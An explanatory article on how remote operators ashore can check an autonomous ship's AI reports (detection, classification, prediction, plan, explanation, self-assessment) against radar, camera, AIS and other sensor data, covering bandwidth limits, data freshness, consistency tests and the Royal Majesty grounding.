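# Remote human verification of AI reports on autonomous ships

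## What does an autonomous ship's AI tell the people on shore?

On an autonomous ship, software does part of the work that a crew would otherwise do, such as keeping a lookout, choosing a course or steering. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls such a ship a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code of May 2026, defines a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree", so the term covers ships with or without a crew on board. To qualify, a ship must have technology that adds to or replaces something the crew on board would otherwise do, so better automation alone is not enough.

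Some or all of that crew can then work from a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. The remote operator is the qualified person on duty there. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when ashore, as IMO (2026) stressed when it announced the code. The company Massterly supervises three cargo vessels from an ROC in Horten, Norway. The centre's screens show the same alarms, camera feeds and layout drawings that a crew has on board, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

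A remote operator can have two powers over the ship. One is to approve or reject a manoeuvre that the AI proposes, if the designers built the system to wait for an answer. The other is to take over a function that had been running autonomously, which IMO calls override. To use either power well, the operator has to know what is around the ship, but an operator on shore in Horten can't see this directly.

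The operator may not have full information about a ship on screen when something happens. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes displays from SEAMLESS, a research project on autonomous shipping. In normal running, the displays show only the most critical information so that one crew can watch several ships. When a ship runs into difficulty, the crew receives an alert and the screens switch to a full overview. So the AI's message may reach a person who was looking at another ship a moment earlier.

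### One encounter with a fishing boat

A statement is anything the onboard AI asserts to a person, whether about the sea, the future or its own condition. A hypothetical encounter shows where these statements come from.

Suppose a crewless cargo ship is heading north on a clear afternoon at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots. A fishing boat 2,600 m ahead and 1,800 m to the right is heading west at 3 metres per second, about 6 knots, so it will cross the ship's path.

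The ship's radar picks up an echo from a boat, and a camera records a small shape near the horizon. The boat has no transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), in which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, so AIS can't provide a third source.

A single radar echo gives only the boat's position. To estimate where the boat is going, software has to link echoes from several radar sweeps and combine them with camera data. This produces a track, which is a continually updated estimate of one object's position, course and speed. Meanwhile, a program trained on pictures of vessels classifies the shape in the camera image, here as "fishing boat".

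The next step is to extend both courses into the future. The boat needs 600 seconds to reach the ship's path. By then the ship will have covered 3,000 m and be 400 m past the crossing point, so the boat will pass 400 m astern. The two will be closest about a minute earlier, when they are only some 200 m apart. This distance is called the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance two ships will reach if both keep their course and speed.

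The planning software is set to keep a wider margin, so it looks for another course. An immediate 30-degree turn to starboard (right) would raise the CPA to about 930 m and take the ship behind the boat. It would also fit the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Rule 15 applies when two power-driven vessels are crossing with a risk of collision. The vessel that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. On its old course, the ship would have crossed ahead of the boat.

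The operator sees a line or two of text beside a chart, such as "Fishing boat on the starboard bow, will pass 400 m astern, turning to starboard under rule 15, navigation system within design limits." This message contains six separate claims, each of which can be wrong on its own.

### What would show each statement to be false

| Kind of statement | In the encounter | What would show it to be false |
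|---|---|---|
| Detection | "There is a vessel" | Nothing floats at that position, and the echo came from waves or rain |
| Classification | "It is a fishing boat" | A clear image shows another kind of vessel |
| Prediction | "It will pass 400 m astern" | The boat's true course or speed leads somewhere else |
| Plan | "The ship will turn to starboard" | The heading stays the same or swings to port |
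| Explanation | "Because rule 15 applies" | Another rule governs the encounter, or the software chose the turn on other grounds |
| Self-assessment | "The system is within its design limits" | Wind, waves, position or equipment lie outside those limits |

For detection, the table covers only false alarms. When the software misses a boat, it sends no message, so the operator has no report to check. The operator can find the error only by searching the sensor data without a prompt.

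A classification can be correct but too coarse. Rule 18 of the COLREGs obliges the cargo ship to keep clear of a boat that is fishing with nets or other gear that restricts its movement, whichever side the boat is on. The same boat doesn't have this priority on its way home. The label "fishing boat" fits both cases, so the operator would have to look for the gear, or for the shapes that a boat must display while fishing.

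The prediction is sensitive to small errors in its inputs. If the boat is really making 3.5 metres per second, one knot more than the track shows, it reaches the ship's line after 514 seconds, when the ship is still 29 m short of the crossing point. The two would then collide or very nearly so. The prediction also assumes that both vessels keep their course and speed, but the plan in the same message is for the ship to turn. Once it does, the boat will not pass 400 m astern, and the outcome will not show whether the prediction was sound. The operator has to test it by checking the position, course and speed that went into it.

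An AI can report its plan accurately even when the plan is bad. The statement that the ship will turn to starboard is true if the ship does so, even if it turns towards a sandbank. An operator asked to approve the turn needs to judge whether it is safe, which is a separate question from whether the AI has reported it correctly. An accurate report of a dangerous plan is useful because it gives the operator time to reject the plan.

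The explanation can be wrong in two ways. Rule 15 may not apply to the encounter, for instance because the boat has its nets out, though the turn to starboard might still be right for another reason. Or rule 15 may apply, but the planning software may not have used it to choose the turn. For example, the software may have picked the course that used the least fuel and time while keeping a set distance, and a separate program may have added the rule afterwards. Camera images and radar echoes can't show whether this happened. Somebody would have to examine the software's records, or rerun the encounter with one fact changed and see whether the plan changes.

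The self-assessment compares the system's current state with its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a particular function can operate as designed. IMO says the design documents should include geographical boundaries, maximum wind speed and wave height, and foreseeable malfunctions. It also wants each autonomous system to be able to detect whether its current state meets its ODD. An operator can check a wind limit against a weather report, but a hidden fault is much harder to detect because the self-assessment may rely on the same equipment that has failed. For example, a radar that has lost its range shows the same empty picture as a working radar on an empty sea.

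### Transparency and explainability

Mica Endsley, an American human factors researcher, distinguishes transparency from explainability. She uses transparency to mean showing what the system perceives and is doing in real time, and explainability to mean showing, in retrospect, the logic and factors behind its choices. In this list, the vessel, its class, its expected path, the planned turn and the state of the system fall under transparency, while "Because rule 15 applies" falls under explainability.

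A chart showing the boat's track, the two projected paths and the new course is transparent even if it gives no reason for the turn. A sentence citing rule 15 explains the turn, but without a chart the operator cannot see the situation that led to it. The chart is probably more useful to an operator with a few minutes to decide, because they can check it against a camera image or a radar echo. The reason becomes useful when the plan looks strange, because it may reveal something the operator has missed or a mistake earlier in the system's processing.

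In older work, Endsley described situation awareness as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next, and IMO defines it in the same three parts. A transparent display supplies all three ready-made. An operator who accepts the display adopts the AI's account of the situation, including any errors.

### Why check an AI that is usually right?

These systems may still perform well. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports test data suggesting that AI lookout aids reduce the risk of collision on crewed ships. The people quoted are the head of Orca AI, which sells such an aid, and a ship manager who introduced it on 100 ships, so neither is neutral. But suppose they are right and the AI is very good.

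An AI that is right nearly every time will still send some wrong messages. If a ship meets 20 other vessels a day and its AI's message is correct in 999 encounters out of 1,000, it will send a wrong message about once every 50 days. An operator with three such ships will receive one about every 17 days. Most of these errors will be harmless, since most vessels pass at a distance whatever the AI reports about them. These figures are invented, but even with realistic ones, an operator deciding about a particular encounter could not tell from a high average success rate whether the message about it was correct.

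Errors also pass down the chain. If the track gives the wrong speed, the prediction will be wrong, the plan will be based on that prediction, and the explanation may cite a rule for a situation that does not exist. The message will still be consistent, because every part of it comes from the same mistake, so reading it more carefully will not help the operator find the error. The operator needs information from outside the chain, which in practice means data closer to the sensors.

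On a crewed ship, the officer of the watch constantly checks what the ship's systems report, mostly by looking up from the displays at the sea. Nobody had to design this check, and it is lost when the officer is taken off the bridge.

### How far operation had come by late 2026

According to IMO, few ships were crewless or remotely operated in May 2026, though a growing number were in trials.

Yara Birkeland, the best-known autonomous cargo ship, still sails with people on board. The 80-metre electric container ship has carried fertiliser between Porsgrunn and Brevik in Norway since April 2022. Aasen reports in *Plain sailing for Yara Birkeland*, published by the group that built the ship's technology, that the crew had shrunk from five to three, that the law required people on the bridge at all times, and that a manager hoped for crewless sailing in 2025. That did not happen in 2025. In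 February 2026, Massterly began a trial in which one person ashore supervised Yara Birkeland and two other ships, Marit and Therese, but all three had bridge teams aboard, Workboat365 reports. The trial is part of a project to move the chief engineer's job ashore and did not cover navigation. From shore, the engineer monitors and controls power management, ballast water and deck machinery, according to Kongsberg Maritime. Marit, which carries groceries across the Oslofjord, still had two people on board in July 2026 while awaiting final approval, according to Krogness.

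Some smaller vessels have gone further and work with nobody on board. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre craft, inspects pipelines and other equipment on the seabed. OE Digital's *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* (2025) reports that Norway's maritime authority allowed it to work without a support vessel nearby. By May 2026 it was also working in British waters. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) calls it "fully autonomous", but the Norwegian permit was for operation entirely by remote control, which is better evidence of who is in charge. A second vessel of the same type has since joined it, and Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, reports that the pair are in the North Sea and Australian waters. Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, also runs several vessels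 without people on board for coastal surveillance in the Middle East. The company says in Haagensen (2026), *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, that its operators monitor them from shore and step in when needed.

Plans for large ocean-going ships are more modest. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a concept study for a very large ore carrier whose crew would stay on board and leave the bridge only in defined low-risk conditions, such as open ocean.

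Cargo ships that steer themselves still carry people who can look out of the window, and people steer the best-documented crewless vessel remotely. In 2026, it was still rare for a ship to navigate by itself with nobody aboard and only a remote operator to check what its AI reported. Most of the evidence on how well such checks work comes from simulators and other kinds of transport.

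## What sensor data can a remote operator see?

An operator on shore who doubts the message about the fishing boat needs raw sensor data, meaning sensor output that software has not yet interpreted, such as a camera image or a radar return. How much the operator can learn from it depends on the sensor, what the ship's software has already discarded, and how much data the link to shore can carry.

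### What each sensor measures

A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives the distance and direction of whatever reflected them. It works in the dark and usually in fog. But waves and rain also reflect the pulses, and this clutter can hide a small boat or look like one. On a raw radar picture, an operator can see where an echo is, how strong it is and whether it returns on every sweep, but not what kind of vessel produced it.

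Radar is also coarse. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that X-band radar can separate objects 0.5 to 1 degree apart. The fishing boat in the earlier example is about 3,160 m away, where one degree spans 55 m, so the boat and a buoy 30 m to its side could merge into one echo. S-band radar has a longer wavelength and works better in bad weather, but objects must be 1 to 2.3 degrees apart for it to separate them.

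A ship's radar may not cover every direction. *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026) describes an uncrewed vessel whose radar covered distances from 50 to 1,612 m and had a 65-degree blind sector astern. Other vessels sometimes disappeared into that sector. An operator who doesn't know about a blind sector could assume that no vessels are there.

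A visible-light camera gives the view closest to the one from a bridge window. The operator can often make out a vessel's type, lights and rough heading, but not its distance. Darkness, haze, rain and glare degrade the image.

Even a clear image may lack the detail an operator needs. Suppose the ship has a 1080p camera (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) with a 40-degree field of view. At 3,160 m, each pixel spans about 1.1 m, so a 15-metre boat is at most 13 pixels wide. The two cones that a boat displays while fishing are at least 0.6 m wide on larger boats and may be smaller on this one, so each spans about half a pixel. The operator couldn't tell from this image whether rule 18 gives the boat priority. A zoom lens would help, as would a small drone flying ahead of the ship. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes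 Soares, 2025) includes the drone option in its survey.

A thermal infrared camera records heat, so it works at night and can show a warm engine or a person in the water. Heavy rain and warm backgrounds reduce contrast. Liu and colleagues give a typical resolution of 640 by 512 pixels, at which the same boat would be about 4 pixels wide.

Lidar times laser pulses instead of radio pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, with distances accurate to a few centimetres. A person can see the shape of a quay and the gap to it directly in these points. Rain, snow, haze and reflections from the water interfere with lidar, and its range is short. The lidar in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* was reliable only to 50 m, so it would help with docking but not with a boat 3 km away.

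AIS gives the operator a text readout of what other vessels report about themselves, and doesn't measure the surroundings. Its weaknesses, according to Liu and colleagues, include crews switching off the transmitter, false signals and radio interference. The data can also be out of date. Many small craft transmit only every 30 seconds, and a boat travelling at 3 metres per second moves 90 metres in that time.

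A satellite positioning receiver works out the ship's position from the arrival times of satellite signals. Jamming drowns these signals out, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. The operator sees coordinates, the time and some measure of signal quality, and false coordinates can look normal. A false position affects the distance to any vessel known only from AIS, since the software gets that distance by comparing two reported positions. The distance to the fishing boat on radar isn't affected, because radar measures from the ship itself.

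Microphones matter most in fog, when the COLREGs require vessels to make sound signals. *Situational Awareness in Autonomous Shipping Ship Domain in Remote MASS Operation* (Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu) lists a microphone among the onboard sensors. One long blast followed by two short ones could come from a fishing vessel, a sailing vessel or several other kinds of vessel. Wind and engine noise can mask signals, and a single microphone can't show which direction a sound came from. Sound from 3,160 m away also arrives about 9 seconds late.

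### What the software throws away

The ship's software combines these sources in four steps into a single picture of the surroundings, called fused data. Each step loses information that an operator might want.

First, the software detects objects. It keeps radar echoes above a set strength and drops weaker ones. A higher threshold removes more clutter but also more small boats. Camera software likewise drops shapes that it scores as unlikely to be objects. Its accuracy varies with the type of object. *Towards Certifiable Autonomous Local Public Transport on Waterways* (Schümann, 2025) describes the MS Wavelab, a 21-metre research catamaran in Kiel, Germany, whose camera software was trained on a set of 50,000 labelled images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its average precision was 0.85 for navigation marks and 0.37 for dredgers, which were rare in the images.

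Second, the software matches detections to existing tracks. It predicts where each tracked object should be now and accepts detections within a region around that point, known as a gate. A detection outside every gate may start a provisional track, which the software deletes if no further detections support it. So if the fishing boat turns sharply, the software can reject the first echo that shows the turn because it falls outside the gate, while the display continues to show the old course.

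Third, the software updates the track. A common method is to take a weighted average:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how uncertain the predicted and measured values are. Suppose the software predicts a distance of 3,100 m with a standard error of 20 m, and the radar measures 3,150 m with a standard error of 10 m. Then K is 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8, and the new estimate is 3,140 m. The operator sees this estimate but not the 50 m gap between the prediction and the measurement. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gap that large should arise by chance only about once in 40 updates, so it may be an early sign that the boat has changed speed or course.

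Designs differ in how they set the weights. *NavEYE* (2026) accounts for how radar accuracy changes with distance, and gives data less weight as they age. According to Schümann, the Wavelab merges detections by fixed rules based on distance, bearing and type of detection, rather than using a weighted average of this kind.

Fourth, the software classifies the object. It might score the shape in the image at 0.55 for "fishing boat" and 0.40 for "pleasure craft", then send only the higher-scoring label. The operator would treat that label with more caution if the software also sent the second score.

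Fusion can also hide which sensors support a track. The Wavelab's developers inspected its fused objects by hand and found that most combined radar with either AIS or the sea chart, and only some also used the camera and lidar. An operator might assume that a camera had confirmed a vessel when none had. A display could prevent this by showing the source and age of each value, for example "distance: radar, 1 second ago". It couldn't recover the weak echoes, though. The Wavelab's X-band radar groups echoes and tracks objects before it passes anything to the fusion software, so the first losses happen inside the radar unit.

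### How much the link can carry

Uncompressed 1080p video at 30 frames a second, with 24 bits for each pixel, takes about 1.5 Gbit/s:

1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 30 ≈ 1.49 billion bits per second

Sending a list of 50 tracks once a second, at 100 bytes per track, takes 50 × 100 × 8 = 40,000 bits per second, or 40 kbit/s. One raw video stream needs about 37,000 times that capacity.

Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025), in *FjordLink*, measured what a real ship can send. Over four months, they tested the Wavelab's connections in the Kiel Fjord through Starlink, a network of low-orbit satellites, and through two 5G mobile networks. They aimed for 50 Mbit/s in each direction, so the test couldn't show capacity above that. The results with the ship under way were:

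| Link | Median round trip | Round trip exceeded 1% of the time | Mean upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 46 ms | 82 ms | 36 Mbit/s |
| 5G, first operator | 41 ms | 1,376 ms | 41 Mbit/s |
| 5G, second operator | 38 ms | 450 ms | 49 Mbit/s |

The 5G networks had slightly shorter typical delays than Starlink, but their worst delays were many times longer. None of the links could carry even 4% of one uncompressed video stream. Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu argue that the ROC should have the same data as the ship. That is feasible for tracks and instrument readings, but not for uncompressed video.

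Denizer and colleagues conclude that coastal mobile networks can already support remote operation with several cameras. *Considerations on data capacity in 5G networks for MASS vessel communication* (2025), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime, concludes instead that public 5G networks lack the upload capacity for remote control of ships. Public networks give most of their capacity to downloads, whereas a ship mainly needs to upload. The findings probably differ because the Kiel measurements covered 17 km of fjord beside a city, while the Norwegian analysis was especially concerned with ships outside normal network coverage.

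Mobile links can vary widely within a single harbour. Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025), in *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, tested a remotely controlled vessel in Emden, Germany, where the signal weakened near cranes and dry docks. On one operator's 5G network, the average video delay was 63 to 86 ms and 3 to 5% of video packets were lost. On another operator's older LTE network, the delay was 85 to 131 ms, but 15 to 24% of packets were lost. These delays were all far below the 2,500 ms limit for video that the team took from Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. A display showing only the delay would have made the LTE link seem reliable while the picture was breaking up. When two control stations used that link at once, the connection failed.

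Farther from land, the ship depends on satellites. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) measured the connection on two ships in December 2025 and July 2026. Data took about 20 ms to travel from the ship to Starlink's ground network and back, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for older satellites in high orbit. One ship had 44 outages in 83.5 hours and the other had 364 in 131.7 hours, but most lasted about a second or less. A bridge probably caused many of the second ship's outages by blocking part of the sky at its berth in Dubrovnik.

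Converting video on board can add to the link delay that an operator experiences. Schümann reports that video round trips on the Wavelab take between 30 ms and 3 seconds, depending on coverage, plus 100 to 400 ms when an onboard computer has to convert the video to another format. At 12 knots, a ship moves about 12 m during a 2-second delay. That could matter a great deal next to a quay, though it hardly matters for a boat 3 km away.

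### Ways to send evidence

Since the ship can't send all its sensor data, its designers have to choose what the operator gets. In the "remote human-on-the-loop" design from the Technical University of Denmark, the ship navigates by itself while a person in the control centre supervises and can step in. The computers on board therefore need the full sensor streams, and the centre needs enough information to follow and check what they are doing.

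The table compares four kinds of evidence. The times assume a 5 Mbit/s link, the rate that *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025) treats as necessary for high-resolution live video.

| Evidence | Load on the link | What the operator can check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track list | 40 kbit/s for 50 tracks | The positions, courses and speeds behind a prediction | Anything the software failed to detect |
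| Image crop, 400 × 300 pixels | 2.9 Mbit uncompressed, or 0.6 seconds | Whether a vessel is there and what kind it is | Everything outside the crop |
| Compressed video | About 5 Mbit/s per camera | Movement and the wider scene, including vessels the software missed | Small or faint details |
| Raw data on request | 50 Mbit for one full 1080p image, or 10 seconds | Fine detail | Anything the operator doesn't think to request |

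A crop is sharp and uses little bandwidth, but the software only crops around objects it detects, so the operator won't receive a crop of a boat the software missed. Video shows the whole scene, so a ship that sends crops should probably also send at least one video stream that the operator can search. On the Wavelab, people on shore can choose which camera to watch.

Uncompressed still images are more practical to send than uncompressed video, which needs 1.5 Gbit/s. At Starlink's average upload rate in Kiel, one full image would take 1.4 seconds to send, whereas ten seconds of video would take about 7 minutes. Raw radar data is smaller still. If a radar records 2,048 directions and 1,024 distances with 8 bits for each point, one sweep is about 17 Mbit. Sending a sweep every 1.25 seconds would need about 13 Mbit/s, which a good link can carry.

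Compressing the video from 1.5 Gbit/s to 5 Mbit/s leaves one bit in 300. Video compression works mostly by sending the changes between frames and simplifying fine texture, so it can smooth away a boat 13 pixels wide on a grey sea. Missing packets can leave smeared or frozen blocks until the next complete frame arrives. The Wavelab's developers also use software that lowers the resolution and frame rate when the link is congested. Halving the resolution in each direction would leave the boat 6 or 7 pixels wide.

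The onboard software may work from a better image than the one that reaches the shore, so the AI may be right about a reported boat that the operator can't see on screen. The operator should ask for an uncompressed crop before dismissing the report.

### Are the data fresh and unaltered?

Each image or measurement should include the time the sensor captured it. The arrival time is a poor substitute because data can wait in a queue on the ship. A frozen picture of a calm sea looks much like a live one, so the screen needs to show a running frame counter or the picture's age.

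A time stamp is only as accurate as the clock that produced it. Schümann reports that the Wavelab's computers were not yet precisely synchronised and that its fusion software prioritised recent data over exactly matched data. Small timing mismatches matter most during a turn. If a ship is turning at one degree per second and the compass reading is one second older than the camera image, the software's bearing for the boat will be off by one degree. At a range of 3,160 m, that error puts the boat 55 m from its true position.

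The ROC can check how old an image is without trusting the ship's clock. It sends a random number, and the ship's camera attaches that number to the next image it takes. If the image comes back 0.4 seconds later with the right number, it can't be more than 0.4 seconds old. This works only if the camera, or a trusted computer beside it, attaches the number when the image is taken.

The Wavelab sends its data to a data centre on land through an encrypted tunnel, which uses secret keys to detect tampering on the way. The tunnel can't detect changes made before the data enter it or after they leave it. A digital signature can cover more of the route. The camera computes the signature from the image and a secret key, and the ROC uses the matching public key to check that the image hasn't changed since. Compression changes the image, so the original signature doesn't match the video that the operator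 watches. The ship can sign the compressed version separately and keep the signed original on board for later comparison.

A valid signature shows that the data came from a particular device and have not changed since, but not that they are correct. If an AIS receiver picks up a false position and signs it, the signature will still be valid. To find the error, the operator has to compare the AIS data with data from another sensor.

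## How can a report about the surroundings be checked against sensor data?

To check a report about the surroundings, the operator compares it with data that did not go into it. The check has five steps:

1. Identify the claim. "Fishing boat on the starboard bow" makes one claim about position and another about class, and each needs its own check.
2. Find a source that did not produce the claim.
3. Align the two in time and place, so that both describe the same moment on the same map.
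4. Compare them, allowing for the normal error of each.
5. Accept the claim, reject it or leave it undecided.

Sensor data often can't confirm or contradict a report, so the operator needs a third outcome for these cases. If fog hides the horizon, a camera image with no boat in it neither contradicts nor supports a report of a boat 3 km away. The operator then has to find another source or treat the report as unverified.

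### Checking a position

In the earlier encounter, the software places the fishing boat 3,160 m away, about 35 degrees to the right of the bow. The operator can call up a raw radar sweep and look for an echo there. This checks how the software processed the radar data, but not the radar itself. A radar fault would affect both the sweep and the track, so the operator needs another sensor, such as a second radar or a thermal camera, to check for one.

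The next step is to align the data in time. The boat's position relative to the ship changes by about 5.8 m every second, so a sweep from 10 seconds ago shows the boat about 58 m from where it is now. It is safer to compare the sweep with the position that the track gave at the moment of the sweep than to move the old echo forward using the track's speed, which may be wrong.

To align the report with the sensor data in space, the checker converts both to the same coordinates. A camera with a 40-degree field of view that points straight ahead covers only 20 degrees to each side, so it wouldn't show this boat. If the camera points 30 degrees to starboard, the boat should appear roughly 220 pixels right of centre in an image 1,920 pixels wide. A boat at that position supports the reported bearing but not the reported distance.

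For two sources that both give a full position, there is a standard consistency test:

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

- ν (the Greek letter nu) is the difference between the two positions, written as a column of two numbers, such as metres east and metres north.
- νᵀ is the same difference written as a row, so that the multiplication produces a single number.
- S is the covariance matrix of the difference. Its diagonal holds the variance on each axis, which is the standard deviation squared. The other entries show how far the errors on the two axes rise and fall together.
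- S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. Multiplying by it works like dividing by the variance, so a gap counts for less where the measurements are rough.
- d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the gap counted in standard deviations and then squared.

If the errors are normally distributed, average zero and have the covariance S, then d² follows a chi-square distribution. For two dimensions, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a 99% threshold of about 9.21, so two correct readings of the same object would exceed it about once in 100 comparisons. Tracking software uses this formula for the gates described earlier. *NavEYE* uses d to match AIS reports with radar tracks, and includes speed and course as well as position.

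Suppose AIS places a ship 200 m east of where radar places it. The AIS position has a standard deviation of 30 m on each axis and the radar position one of 40 m. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to 900 + 1,600 = 2,500, so the combined standard deviation is 50 m:

d² = 200²/50² + 0²/50² = 16

That is well above 9.21. Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 3,000 comparisons, so the operator should reject the claim that the two readings agree.

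The test doesn't show which reading is wrong, or whether either is. A ship travelling at 10 metres per second covers 200 metres in 20 seconds, so the AIS message may just be old. A fresh message would settle this. The two readings may also belong to different vessels. On a 300-metre ship, the satellite antenna that supplies the AIS position could be 200 metres from the part of the hull that reflects the radar pulse. The operator's own ship could also have a false position, which would shift every radar echo on the chart the same way, so checking other vessels would help detect this error.

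A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. With a standard deviation of 50 m, any gap up to about 152 m passes, which is large compared with a predicted CPA of 200 m. A report also passes more easily when the data are poor. If the combined standard deviation were 100 m, the same 200 m gap would give d² = 4 and pass. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) gives an example in which the less certain of two measurements has the smaller Mahalanobis distance although it is farther from the track. The display should therefore show the expected error next to the result.

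A computer can run the test on every track, but at a 1% false alarm rate, with 50 tracks each compared once per second, the operator would get a false alarm every 2 seconds on average. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) offers a rule, designed for teams of robots, that would help here. The software labels a robot "suspect" only after a set number of failures in a row, and declares a fault after a longer run. When the estimate is too uncertain, it stops declaring new faults and marks the data as temporarily uninformative, which corresponds to "undecided" in the ship check.

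If a ship's software waited for three failures in a row before raising an alarm, and successive errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every 5.6 hours. Real errors often last for several readings, so the true rate would be higher. The delay is also a drawback when a real error appears close to the ship.

### When both sources carry the same mistake

The test assumes that the two sources make their errors independently. Suppose another vessel broadcasts an AIS position 2 km from its true one, and the ship's radar can't detect that vessel. The software then builds a track from the AIS messages alone, as *NavEYE* does when only one source is available. An operator who compares the "fused" position with the AIS position finds no difference, so d² is 0, the best possible score, even though the position is wrong by 2 km.

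The mistake is in S. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the errors have in common. When both values come from one message, their errors are identical, so the variance is 900 + 900 − 2 × 900 = 0 and the difference is always zero, however wrong the message is.

Agreement that is too close can therefore be a warning. For two independent readings in two dimensions, d² averages 2 and falls below 0.1 only about 5% of the time. Five such values in a row would be very unlikely by chance, so they suggest either that the readings share a source or that S is too large.

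The passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 after an automatic check failed for this reason. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the error to the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver, which came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not account for wind, current or waves, which pushed the ship steadily west of its route.

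The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and was set to sound an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 m. Once the receiver had switched modes, both positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed sensor, so they stayed almost identical as the ship drifted and the alarm never sounded. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer hadn't programmed the autopilot to read the flag. The only signs of the mode change were a one-second series of chirps and small letters on the receiver, which was in the chart room behind the main console.

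The crew's manual checks had the same flaw. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots matched the electronic map and could not reveal a GPS error. A second receiver used Loran-C, a network of radio stations on land, and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two officers testified that they had compared the receivers from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked them.

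On the second evening, the chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. A radar echo appeared at about the expected time, bearing and distance, and he took it for the buoy, although glare on the water kept him from seeing it. The echo probably came from another buoy, about 15 nautical miles from the right one. He had used the displayed position to identify the echo, so the echo couldn't confirm that position.

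The second officer, who took over the watch, never found the next buoy but told the master he had seen it. He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The ship grounded near Nantucket Island about 17 nautical miles from where the officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

According to the NTSB, an alarm that compared GPS with Loran-C might have prevented the accident. A rough calculation supports this. The ship drifted about half a nautical mile per hour, and near Bermuda the positions from the two receivers normally differed by up to a mile. If the alarm had a limit of 2 miles and the normal difference offset the first mile of drift, a steady drift would still have set it off after about 6 hours, more than a day before the grounding.

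Many pairs of sources on an autonomous ship depend on the same device, message or program, so the person checking a report needs to identify what each pair shares.

| Values compared | What they share | An error that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Fused track and AIS position | The AIS message, if no other sensor supports the track | A false broadcast position |
| Satellite position and dead-reckoned position | Heading and speed sensors, if the receiver has switched to dead reckoning | Drift from wind and current |
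| Radar and camera positions on a chart | The ship's own position and compass heading | A false position or heading that shifts both |
| Class label and crop from the same camera | The camera | Glare, dirt or darkness that hides part of the vessel |

### Raw or fused data?

Raw data are independent of the software's decisions about what to detect, match and average, but they take the most work to interpret. An operator has to find the right echo among clutter, judge whether it persists from sweep to sweep and work out where it belongs on the chart. That takes training, and an operator who rarely does it may become slow. A fused picture is quick to read, but it contains the decisions that the operator is trying to check.

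A fused track may also have no current measurement supporting it. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) describes tracking software for road vehicles that continues a track by prediction alone when no measurement matches it. This is sensible when a lorry briefly hides a car, and a ship's software can do the same when a wave hides a small boat. But an operator can't check such a track against the software's prediction, because the track is that prediction. Showing the age of the last matching measurement would tell the operator that the track is not based on current sensor data.

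Gating creates another problem. Every measurement left in the fused data has already passed a version of the consistency test, so running the test again with the same limit can't produce a failure. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that the usual chi-square interpretation holds for the full set of measurements but must be modified for those that pass the gate. With a 99% gate and correct assumptions, the average d² of those that pass falls only from 2 to about 1.9. The larger danger is still that the gate rejects measurements of a sharp turn, so a useful check needs the rejected measurements too.

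A good compromise is to show the operator the positions from radar, AIS and camera side by side before the software merges them. This still relies on each sensor's own detection software, but the operator can quickly see when one source is missing or doesn't match the others. Three lists of 50 tracks would need about 120 kbit/s, a small load even for a poor link. The operator could request raw data only when the lists differ or an error would be dangerous.

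### Checking a class

Radar can't show a vessel's type, so the operator checks the label "fishing boat" mainly against a camera image, usually from the same camera that the software used. The operator may notice that the software has misinterpreted the image, for example by mistaking a yacht for a fishing boat, but can't see what the camera missed because of glare.

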